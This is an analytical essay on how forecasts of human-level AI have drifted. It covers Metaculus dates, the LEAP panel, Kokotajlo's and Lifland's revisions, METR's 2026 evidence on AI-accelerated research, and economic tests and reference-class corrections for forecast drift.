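The Metaculus date slipped by about two years over fourteen months, so the expected wait grew slightly. The date has not changed since, and the wait has shrunk to under six and a half years. The definition may be keeping the date late, because it requires a single system to do several different things, including passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date even if AI matched people at all office work.

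*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute that track and compare the expectations of computer scientists, economists and other experts, superforecasters, and the public. Surveying the same panel repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether opinions have changed or only the respondents have. But LEAP does not yet have a long record, and one of its early results could easily be misread as showing drift.

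LEAP asked its members to consider several scenarios for 2030, including one of rapid progress. The first version of the report gave the result as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Critics, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, pointed out that members had been asked a different question. According to a discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge in 2030 that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who felt sure that progress would be slightly slower than in that scenario might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it. So if experts in a later survey put the probability of rapid progress itself at 40%, the increase would not show that anyone had become more optimistic.

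Panels can also give much later dates than Metaculus. The 2050 median that Lee compared with Benaich's "AGI 2027" came from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, and it is 17 years later than the Metaculus date. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier, but it has demanding requirements for everything else. It is hard to say whether it is stricter overall than Metaculus's definition, so the gap may reflect a real disagreement.

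### Two forecasters' own records

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published a history of their median forecasts for AGI. Since 2025 they have defined AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table uses the history in AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, except for the April 2026 row, which is worked out from a later update.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
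|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | Kokotajlo raised his chance of HLMI by 2040 from 30% to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | | None recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | None recorded |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two tests |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | None recorded, but Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI that year |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
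| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from a forecasting model, and high AI scores on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Both: two versions of that model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
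| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

In early 2025, the same model led Lifland to move his forecast earlier and Kokotajlo to move his later. One version estimated when AI would reach top scores on a test of research engineering, then added time for the gaps between the test and real work. Lifland had expected later dates than the model produced, while Kokotajlo had expected earlier ones. The argument about gaps persuaded Kokotajlo, who suspected that a recent slowdown in the gains from training larger models had made him more receptive to it.

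Over 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later, and his expected wait doubled from two and a half years to five. The year passing without the event he was forecasting could not have caused that shift alone unless he had given 2025 a large share of his probability.

The April 2026 reversal came mainly from new measurements. AI Futures Project switched to an improved version of METR's time-horizon test and added three new AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both brought forward their median dates for an automated coder, an AI that an AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

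Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required of such a coder from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each makes the forecast about six months earlier, or roughly a third of the shift.

By August the team had two more ways to estimate the date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and, separately, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, thought that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months. The uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, close to his April date. The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. The team admitted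 that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

Since the August update, AI Futures Project has also based its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, while others had barely considered it. A forecaster who had been allowing for regulation would give an earlier date under the new rule, even if their view of the technology hadn't changed.

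### Did other forecasters move too?

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the medians of 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, from 2023 to April 2026. It includes only those who published at least two precise forecasts, under a shared definition of AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most medians moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's. During 2025 several moved later, including those of Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd's moved earlier. All forecasts revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

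So other forecasters shared the swing in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates. But FutureSearch's 15 forecasters are not independent, because they read the same test results and talk to each other. Lifland helped persuade Kokotajlo in February 2025, and Kokotajlo reported his August median after a conversation with Greenblatt. The chart's author chose forecasters he thought had the best track records, rounded their revision dates to four dates, and admitted that the shared definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely.

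The 2025 revisions moved dates later even though AI was improving faster than before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he had seen reasonable arguments that AI might be able to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Progress sped up by less than he had thought possible, so forecasters who had already counted on a large acceleration had reason to move their dates later.

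FutureSearch's author linked each change of direction to the companies dominating the news. People expected human-level AI sooner after ChatGPT, later while xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini had the attention, and sooner again with Anthropic's progress in 2026. This is only an impression, but it is consistent with a group that reacts strongly to the latest releases. The author also reported a feeling about which way the next revision would go, which under the martingale rule is a reason to revise immediately.

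### What happened to the short-range forecasts?

AGI forecasts can't yet be scored, but many forecasts about 2025 and 2026 can. In October 2026, Todd compared some of them with what had happened. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts are his own.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
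| AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
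| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were too low, even though both were well above what most other forecasters expected. He predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came within three points of that score more than three years early.

Researchers' forecasts missed by far more on unsolved mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). This was about 28 years before the median date in the 2024 survey. Other groups had expected it sooner, but still not in 2026. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help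 to, by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought that AI might do well on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and still struggle to produce new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

This was one question out of dozens, so it doesn't show that the surveys' HLMI date is also decades too late, but it does cast doubt on how carefully respondents thought about the distant milestones. In 2023 they put HLMI at 2047 and solving a problem of this kind at 2050. Those dates are consistent only if machines could surpass every working mathematician and still need a few more years to solve a famous problem.

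Most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out to be too optimistic. The forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and AI companies can therefore train on huge numbers of problems. Someone who expects AGI to arrive late because most work can't be checked so easily could accept all of these results without changing their forecast much.

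### Why the date moved to 2027

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. They mean the point at which an AI company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

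Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The published part of the evidence comes from an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They were confident, according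 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Lifland and colleagues concluded from the report that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the probability of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive of the three.

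Doubling the speed of progress takes a far larger increase in the speed of research, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. The argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms have to supply three times as much as before. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra puts the factor at two to three.
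2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't increase, progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold.

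Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close to the tenfold estimate and some support for it. But Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and people may overrate how much a tool helps them.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a date from the current speed. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

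| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speedup of software research keeps growing faster with each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation keep rising as they have recently | Late 2027 |
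| Staff's reported gains in productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods draw heavily on data about one company, and three of them rely at least partly on what Anthropic or its staff report. An error in METR's estimate or in Anthropic's figures could therefore affect several dates at once. The first date also comes from the model that had failed to foresee the acceleration. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller effect of 1.2 in May moved that date later. There are several proposed explanations for the model's failure, but no firm conclusion.

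Outsiders can't check most of the case either. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Other forecasters disagreed about how surprising the report was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the report had moved many people towards earlier dates, but that he had already made most of that change himself. AI companies had been warning of rapid progress, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for one of its models. Mowshowitz also argued that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The steadier acceleration is visible when Anthropic's unreleased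 models are included.

When METR's staff included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. They suggested that Anthropic's earlier gains might have been understated, which would exaggerate the recent speedup, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. If 1.4 is the better figure and AI still causes 80% of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a result of 1.3 would have given forecasters much less reason to move their dates to 2027.

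## How can drift be told from ordinary updating?

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates moved later through most of 2025 and earlier in 2026. The two forecasters may have been responding sensibly to news, or they may have been slow to accept it and then had to catch up. A rational forecaster's probability is a martingale, which means that its past changes should not help anyone predict the expected value of its next change. Economists use this fact to test forecasters without judging how much each piece of news should have changed the forecast.

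### Does one revision predict the next?

The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test for repeated forecasts of one fixed event, such as a country's economic growth in 2028. Let *r*(*t*) be the latest revision, meaning the newest forecast minus the one before it. The test fits a line through many pairs of successive revisions:

*r*(*t*) = *a* + *λ* × *r*(*t* − 1) + error

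If *λ* is zero, the last revision does not help predict the next, and the forecaster has made full use of the information in their own past forecasts. If *λ* is positive, the forecaster absorbs news too slowly. For example, with *λ* at 0.4 and *a* at zero, someone who has just cut a growth forecast by one point will on average cut it by another 0.4 points next time. If *λ* is negative, the forecaster overreacts and then reverses part of the revision.

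Nordhaus ran 51 of these tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. He suggested a psychological cause: "we tend to break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly" (quoted in Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2013, *Information Rigidities in Economic Growth Forecasts*).

Later studies found that the result depends heavily on whether researchers test individual forecasters or their average. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern and colleagues, 2014) used nearly 190,000 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2020) used 35 years of monthly American forecasts.

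| Forecasts | *λ* for the average forecast | *λ* for individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 36 countries | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| US growth | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| US inflation | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| US unemployment | 0.40 | −0.11 |

An average forecast can move gradually even if no individual forecaster does. Suppose good news in January should raise everyone's growth forecast by one point. Half of the forecasters read it in January and half in April, and each immediately makes the full revision. The average rises by half a point in January and another half in April, so the first rise predicts the second. The Metaculus date and most survey dates summarize many people's forecasts, so if such a date keeps moving in the same direction, the forecasters may just be updating at different times.

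The American forecasters overreacted slightly as individuals. They also often left their forecasts unchanged (37% of the time for growth), partly because the survey rounds to the nearest tenth of a point. Lahiri and Zhao reran the test treating each unchanged forecast as a revision too small to report, and got nearly the same results. AI forecasters round much more coarsely, often to a whole year.

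A single *λ* can also hide two opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone forecasting AI who makes both errors might revise too much after each new test score and too little after a result that should change the whole forecast.

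### Does the forecaster learn enough to justify the movement?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when the forecaster is sure either way. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

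The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster knows 2*p* − 1 before the news arrives, and the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero because *p* is a martingale. The whole expression therefore has an expected value of zero.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 goes from 0.2 to 0.5, back to 0.2, and up to 0.5 again.

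| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

This forecaster is less certain after three large changes of mind than at the start, but could still be rational, because movement and uncertainty reduction only have to match on average, across all the ways events could have gone. A rational forecaster could follow exactly this path up to one time in ten. The chance is that high only if each rise to 0.5 comes from news that had a 60% chance of ruling out AGI by 2036 and didn't, and the fall to 0.2 comes from news that had a 37.5% chance of making it certain and didn't. The chance of all three steps is then 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4, or 0.1. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a single path starting at 0.2 is enough to reject rationality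 at the usual 5% level only if its total movement exceeds about 2.2, which would take 25 swings of this size.

The test becomes useful when there are many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to about 3,400 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this, and people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, or 1% excluding very small trades. Probabilities from an algorithm that gives the odds during baseball games moved 7% too little.

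However, the test is poor at catching a steady drift in one direction, because it really detects a tendency to return to 50%. A forecaster whose probabilities always rose from 50% to 75% would pass, although anyone could predict the next change. Augenblick and Rabin compared their test with two others on simulated forecasters who made some error in updating. The table shows how often each test detected the error, using 100 series of forecasts.

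| Fault | Excess movement | Correlation with the last change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence too little weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives evidence too much weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

All three tests give false alarms about 5% of the time, so a 6% detection rate amounts to practically no detection. The classic case of drift in AI forecasts is a forecaster who starts out too optimistic and slowly moves to the right answer. Only the simplest test, which checks whether the average change is zero, has much chance of detecting this.

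### Runs in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

Counting the direction of each revision can show whether the two forecasters' AGI medians tend to keep moving the same way. The count and the regression below are new illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's history of those medians and the April 2026 update. Both leave out statements that repeated an earlier date and treat Lifland's change from "2035" to "January 2035" as no change.

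| Forecaster | Revisions, in order | Same direction as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 to April 2026 | 4 earlier, 4 later, 1 earlier | 6 of 8 |
| Lifland, 2021 to April 2026 | 5 earlier, 2 later, 1 earlier | 5 of 7 |

If each revision were equally likely to go either way, regardless of the last one, Kokotajlo's record would show at least this many repeats 14% of the time and Lifland's 23% of the time, so neither record is unusual. Together they have 11 repeats out of 15, and chance would produce at least that many only 6% of the time. But that calculation assumes the two records are independent, and Lifland and Kokotajlo work together and both responded to the same forecasting model in 2025. Equal odds aren't quite the right assumption either, since a median moves later as years pass without AGI, even when there is no news.

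Running Nordhaus's regression on Kokotajlo's nine revisions gives a *λ* of about 0.5, similar to the values for average economic forecasts. But nearly all of this comes from one pair of revisions in 2020, each of which moved the date twenty years earlier. Without that pair, *λ* falls to about 0.05. The dates involved are rough reconstructions, so the pair is weak evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin's test can't be run on these dates at all. They prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster, unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. If someone's expected date jumps from 2030 to 2050 and back, that might be absurd for a person who was sure of AGI by 2060, and unremarkable for one who thought it might take a thousand years. Probabilities avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1. (Medians are worse than expected dates,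 since they needn't be martingales even for a rational forecaster.)

A few published probabilities do refer to a fixed year. In 2022 Lifland raised his chance of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, and Cotra raised hers from 15% to 35%. The excess movement is about 0.08 for Lifland and 0.14 for Cotra, but any rise from a low probability towards 50% produces excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test until the total movement in the data reaches 3, and the total for these two revisions is 0.05.

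### How much of the Metaculus slip was waiting?

The Metaculus median for AGI moved from 2031 in December 2024 to 2033 in February 2026. Some of that two-year slip came from fourteen months passing without AGI. The size of that share depends on how much probability the original forecast gave to those months. The published medians don't show this, so the calculation below, also a new illustration, tries three shapes for the original probability distribution. It treats the crowd as one forecaster who started with a median of mid-2031, six and a half years away, kept the same definition of AGI, and promptly ruled out each month that passed without it.

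| Shape of the original forecast | Chance of AGI in the first 14 months | Slip from waiting | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival unlikely | 4% | 4 months | 20 months |
| Equal chance in each of the next 13 years | 9% | 7 months | 17 months |
| Constant hazard rate | 12% | 14 months | 10 months |

The first row uses a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail, which gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within about two years and a 90% chance within 23. On these assumptions, waiting explains between a sixth and three fifths of the slip. The first row is probably the most realistic, because few people in December 2024 thought AGI, defined to include robotics, had a serious chance of arriving within fourteen months.

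The medians are also rounded to the year, so the slip between them could be anywhere from thirteen months (end of 2031 to start of 2033) to almost three years (start of 2031 to end of 2033). A constant hazard rate would explain all of a thirteen-month slip.

The remainder includes changes in who was forecasting and users who updated late, as well as news. It is also unclear which news would have moved the date later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This gave Kokotajlo good reason to move his date later, because he had expected something close to the scenario. But at 65% of the pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would still come between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in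 computing and staff. Someone who already expected AGI in 2031 could have seen the same results as neutral, or even as a reason to move the date earlier.

### Why the AI record is hard to test

Both tests need far more revisions than AI forecasters have published. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the chance of detecting someone who underweights evidence fell from 63% with a hundred series of forecasts to 13% with ten. The gaps between AI forecasts are also irregular. Kokotajlo's revisions were between two months and more than two years apart, while Dovern and colleagues could compare revisions over fixed three-month periods. The excess-movement test suits irregular records better, because the equality still holds if some forecasts are missing. But that assumes the gaps are unrelated to the forecasts, and people are more likely to announce a date when they have just changed it.

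Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling forecasts of several events to compensate for short series. This works best when the events are separate. AI has only one history, so a surprising model release can move hundreds of forecasts at once, and counting each as independent evidence makes a run look far more significant than it is. Even economists with data on dozens of countries have this problem. Dovern and colleagues excluded forecasts from December 2008, after the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, because including them pushed one estimate of *λ* above 1, which makes no sense in their models.

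A change in definition can make forecasts impossible to compare. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave 2027 as the likely date for a superhuman AI researcher, but this date can't be added to a series of AGI medians because the milestone is different.

Until the outcome is known, even a long, consistent series of forecasts can show only so much. Another of Nordhaus's tests checks whether past revisions predict the forecaster's final error, so nobody can run it for AGI until AGI arrives. Someone with a thoroughly wrong theory of AI can pass the remaining tests because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, beliefs that would be rational in a different world still look rational when there is no outcome to check them against.

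### When a run of revisions is rational

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be on a fast track or a slow one. Each quarter brings either good or bad news, and the news is good 70% of the time on the fast track and 30% of the time on the slow one. After one good quarter, the forecaster's probability of the fast track rises from 50% to 70%. It reaches 84% after two good quarters and 93% after three.

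Even if each revision is the right size, most of a forecaster's revisions will point one way if progress is fast and the other way if it is slow. The expected revision is zero when averaged over both possibilities, but we observe only one of them. A run of surprises about the same unknown quantity, such as how quickly algorithms improve, can therefore produce years of revisions in one direction without any error in the updating. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated eighteen months of progress fits both this explanation and slow updating equally well. To choose between them, we would need to know whether each new forecast took full account of the surprises before it.

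### Should a forecaster make the next revision now?

FutureSearch's author advises people who sense which way they will update next to treat that as a reason to update now. This advice is right if they can predict the average change. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 30% chance, but expects on average to say 40% next month after seeing new evidence, should say 40% today.

But being able to predict the direction of the next revision is not enough to identify drift. In the example above, a forecaster who has just seen one good quarter should put the chance of another at 58%, so the next revision will probably be upwards. Another good quarter would add about 14 points, while a bad one would subtract 20. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so the forecaster should stay at 70%.

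Augenblick and Rabin give a more extreme case, a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. If the campaign lasts 100 days and the politician starts with an even chance, the forecaster can be more than 99% sure that tomorrow's revision will be upwards, by about a third of a percentage point. There is still nothing to gain from revising early, because a gaffe would take the probability to zero. With AGI the directions are reversed. Each year without it slightly lowers the probability that it arrives by a given date, and its arrival would raise that probability to one, so a forecaster shouldn't adjust for a year without AGI before that year has passed.

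The advice also fails if the expected change has nothing to do with evidence. Some people drift towards the opinions of whoever is nearby, as Lifland thinks he partly did in mid-2024. Someone who knows they do this can predict their next revision quite well, but has no reason to make it in advance unless the people nearby are likely to be right.

Predicting revisions to other people's forecasts is more promising, because average forecasts tend to keep moving in the same direction. If the *λ* of 0.4 from economic forecasts also held for AI, a one-year slip in the average date would lead, on average, to a further slip of 0.4 years at the next revision and about two thirds of a year over all future revisions combined. Nobody knows whether that value holds for AI, and this rule would have failed badly at the start of 2026, when the previous year's slip reversed.

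## How can forecasters correct for drift?

Forecasters whose dates keep slipping can adjust the next date by the size of past errors. Construction planners have more practice at this than AI forecasters, and it is easier for them because they can study hundreds of finished projects.

### Learning from other people's overruns

Reference-class forecasting sets aside the details of a plan and asks how similar plans turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested the idea in 1979. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how planners apply it to transport projects:

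1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics, but whose members still resemble the new project.
2. Work out how often projects in the class overran, and by how much.
3. Compare the new project with the class and raise its estimate to match.

The uplift, which is the percentage to add, depends on how much risk of overrun the planners will accept. The British government adopted these uplifts in 2004:

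| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

Planners first used these uplifts on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £400 million for an 80% chance. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, the tram overran by 52% in real terms, which is between the two rail uplifts of 40% and 57%. The project's own risk analysis had put the overrun at 15%, supposedly with 90% certainty. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think this analysis made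 the optimism worse because its inputs were experts' judgements.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) also compared the method with the usual forecasting methods on real projects, and found that it performed best for both cost and time. British guidance in *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* still requires a similar approach, in which planners take their uplift from statistics on similar projects.

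An uplift can remove drift completely if forecasts always underestimate the remaining time by the same proportion. The thesis students predicted 61% of the time they needed, so the correction is to multiply by 1.64. On a 20-year project with the same error, this turns a first forecast of 12.2 years into 20, and a halfway forecast of 6.1 more years into 10 more years, so both forecasts put completion in year 20.

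People don't always use the correction even when they know it. Kahneman once helped write a school curriculum with a team whose members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Planners can also undo the correction in the third step by arguing that their project is safer than the others. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise distrusting such arguments unless objective evidence supports them.

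The main difficulty for AI forecasters is finding a reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30 finished projects, and nobody has built human-level AI. Forecasters could use predictions of narrower milestones instead, but some of those were too early and others too late. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it took about three. Correcting a ten-year forecast by the chess ratio makes it forty years, while the mathematics ratio makes it about one.

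Past predictions of human-level AI are an even worse reference class, because none has come true and we can't yet know how far off they will be. Simon's 1960 forecast of 20 years has now run for 66 years, 3.3 times as long as he expected, and that ratio will keep growing until human-level AI arrives.

A better method also won't correct forecasts that are too low on purpose. Flyvbjerg argues that only accountability works in such cases, including independent reviews and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead. Outsiders can still apply their own uplift to dates from AI companies. Todd found that events company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Counting from December 2026, OpenAI's March 2028 goal for automated AI research is 15 months away, so the same ratios would put it between March 2028 and September 2030. But the ratios come from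 short-range forecasts and may not hold for a harder goal.

### Rerunning a model with measured inputs

An uplift corrects the total but doesn't show which assumption was wrong. A forecaster with an explicit model can replace only the outdated inputs with measured values and run the model again. Crox did this and found that the brain-based forecast was wrong mostly because it assumed algorithms would improve too slowly. This method can correct only the inputs that someone can measure, so the estimate of how much computing AI needs remained as uncertain as before.

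Even a measured input can require a lot of judgement. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast depends on how quickly programmers' speedup from AI, minus one, doubles as the speedup rises from 2 to the required 20. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites surveys of Anthropic's staff in which the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting one from each figure gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which is twelvefold, or a doubling about every two months. The table shows what three readings of this evidence imply, starting from mid-August 2026.

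| Doubling time | Reason for using it | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | The surveys at face value | About May 2027 |
| 3.5 months | One of the models was above Anthropic's long-term trend | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's choice, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt | May 2028 |

The readings differ by a year, although all of them start from the same surveys.

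A forecaster can also keep the model's inputs and discard the simulations that turned out wrong. Lifland and colleagues did this in November by keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. However, simulations that produce an unlikely result may also be unusual in other ways. In most of the ones they kept, AI was already better at choosing experiments than the team's simpler extrapolation assumed. In the middle one, it matched a median human researcher by September 2026. This is partly why the filtered model gave February 2027, while the simpler method gave July or September.

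### How fast is reality moving compared with *AI 2027*?

A dated scenario allows another correction. If reality takes ten months to cover what the scenario covers in six and a half, its pace is 65%. Let *s* be the date when the scenario was published, *d* the date it gives for some event and *m* the pace. If the pace stays the same, the event will happen at

*s* + (*d* − *s*) / *m*

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months, in December 2027.

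People have compared reality with the scenario several times. The dates in the last column come from the formula.

| When | What they compared | Result | Takeoff starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Predictions for August 2025 | One month behind | June 2027 |
| February 2026 | Measurable predictions for 2025 | 65% of the pace | December 2027 |
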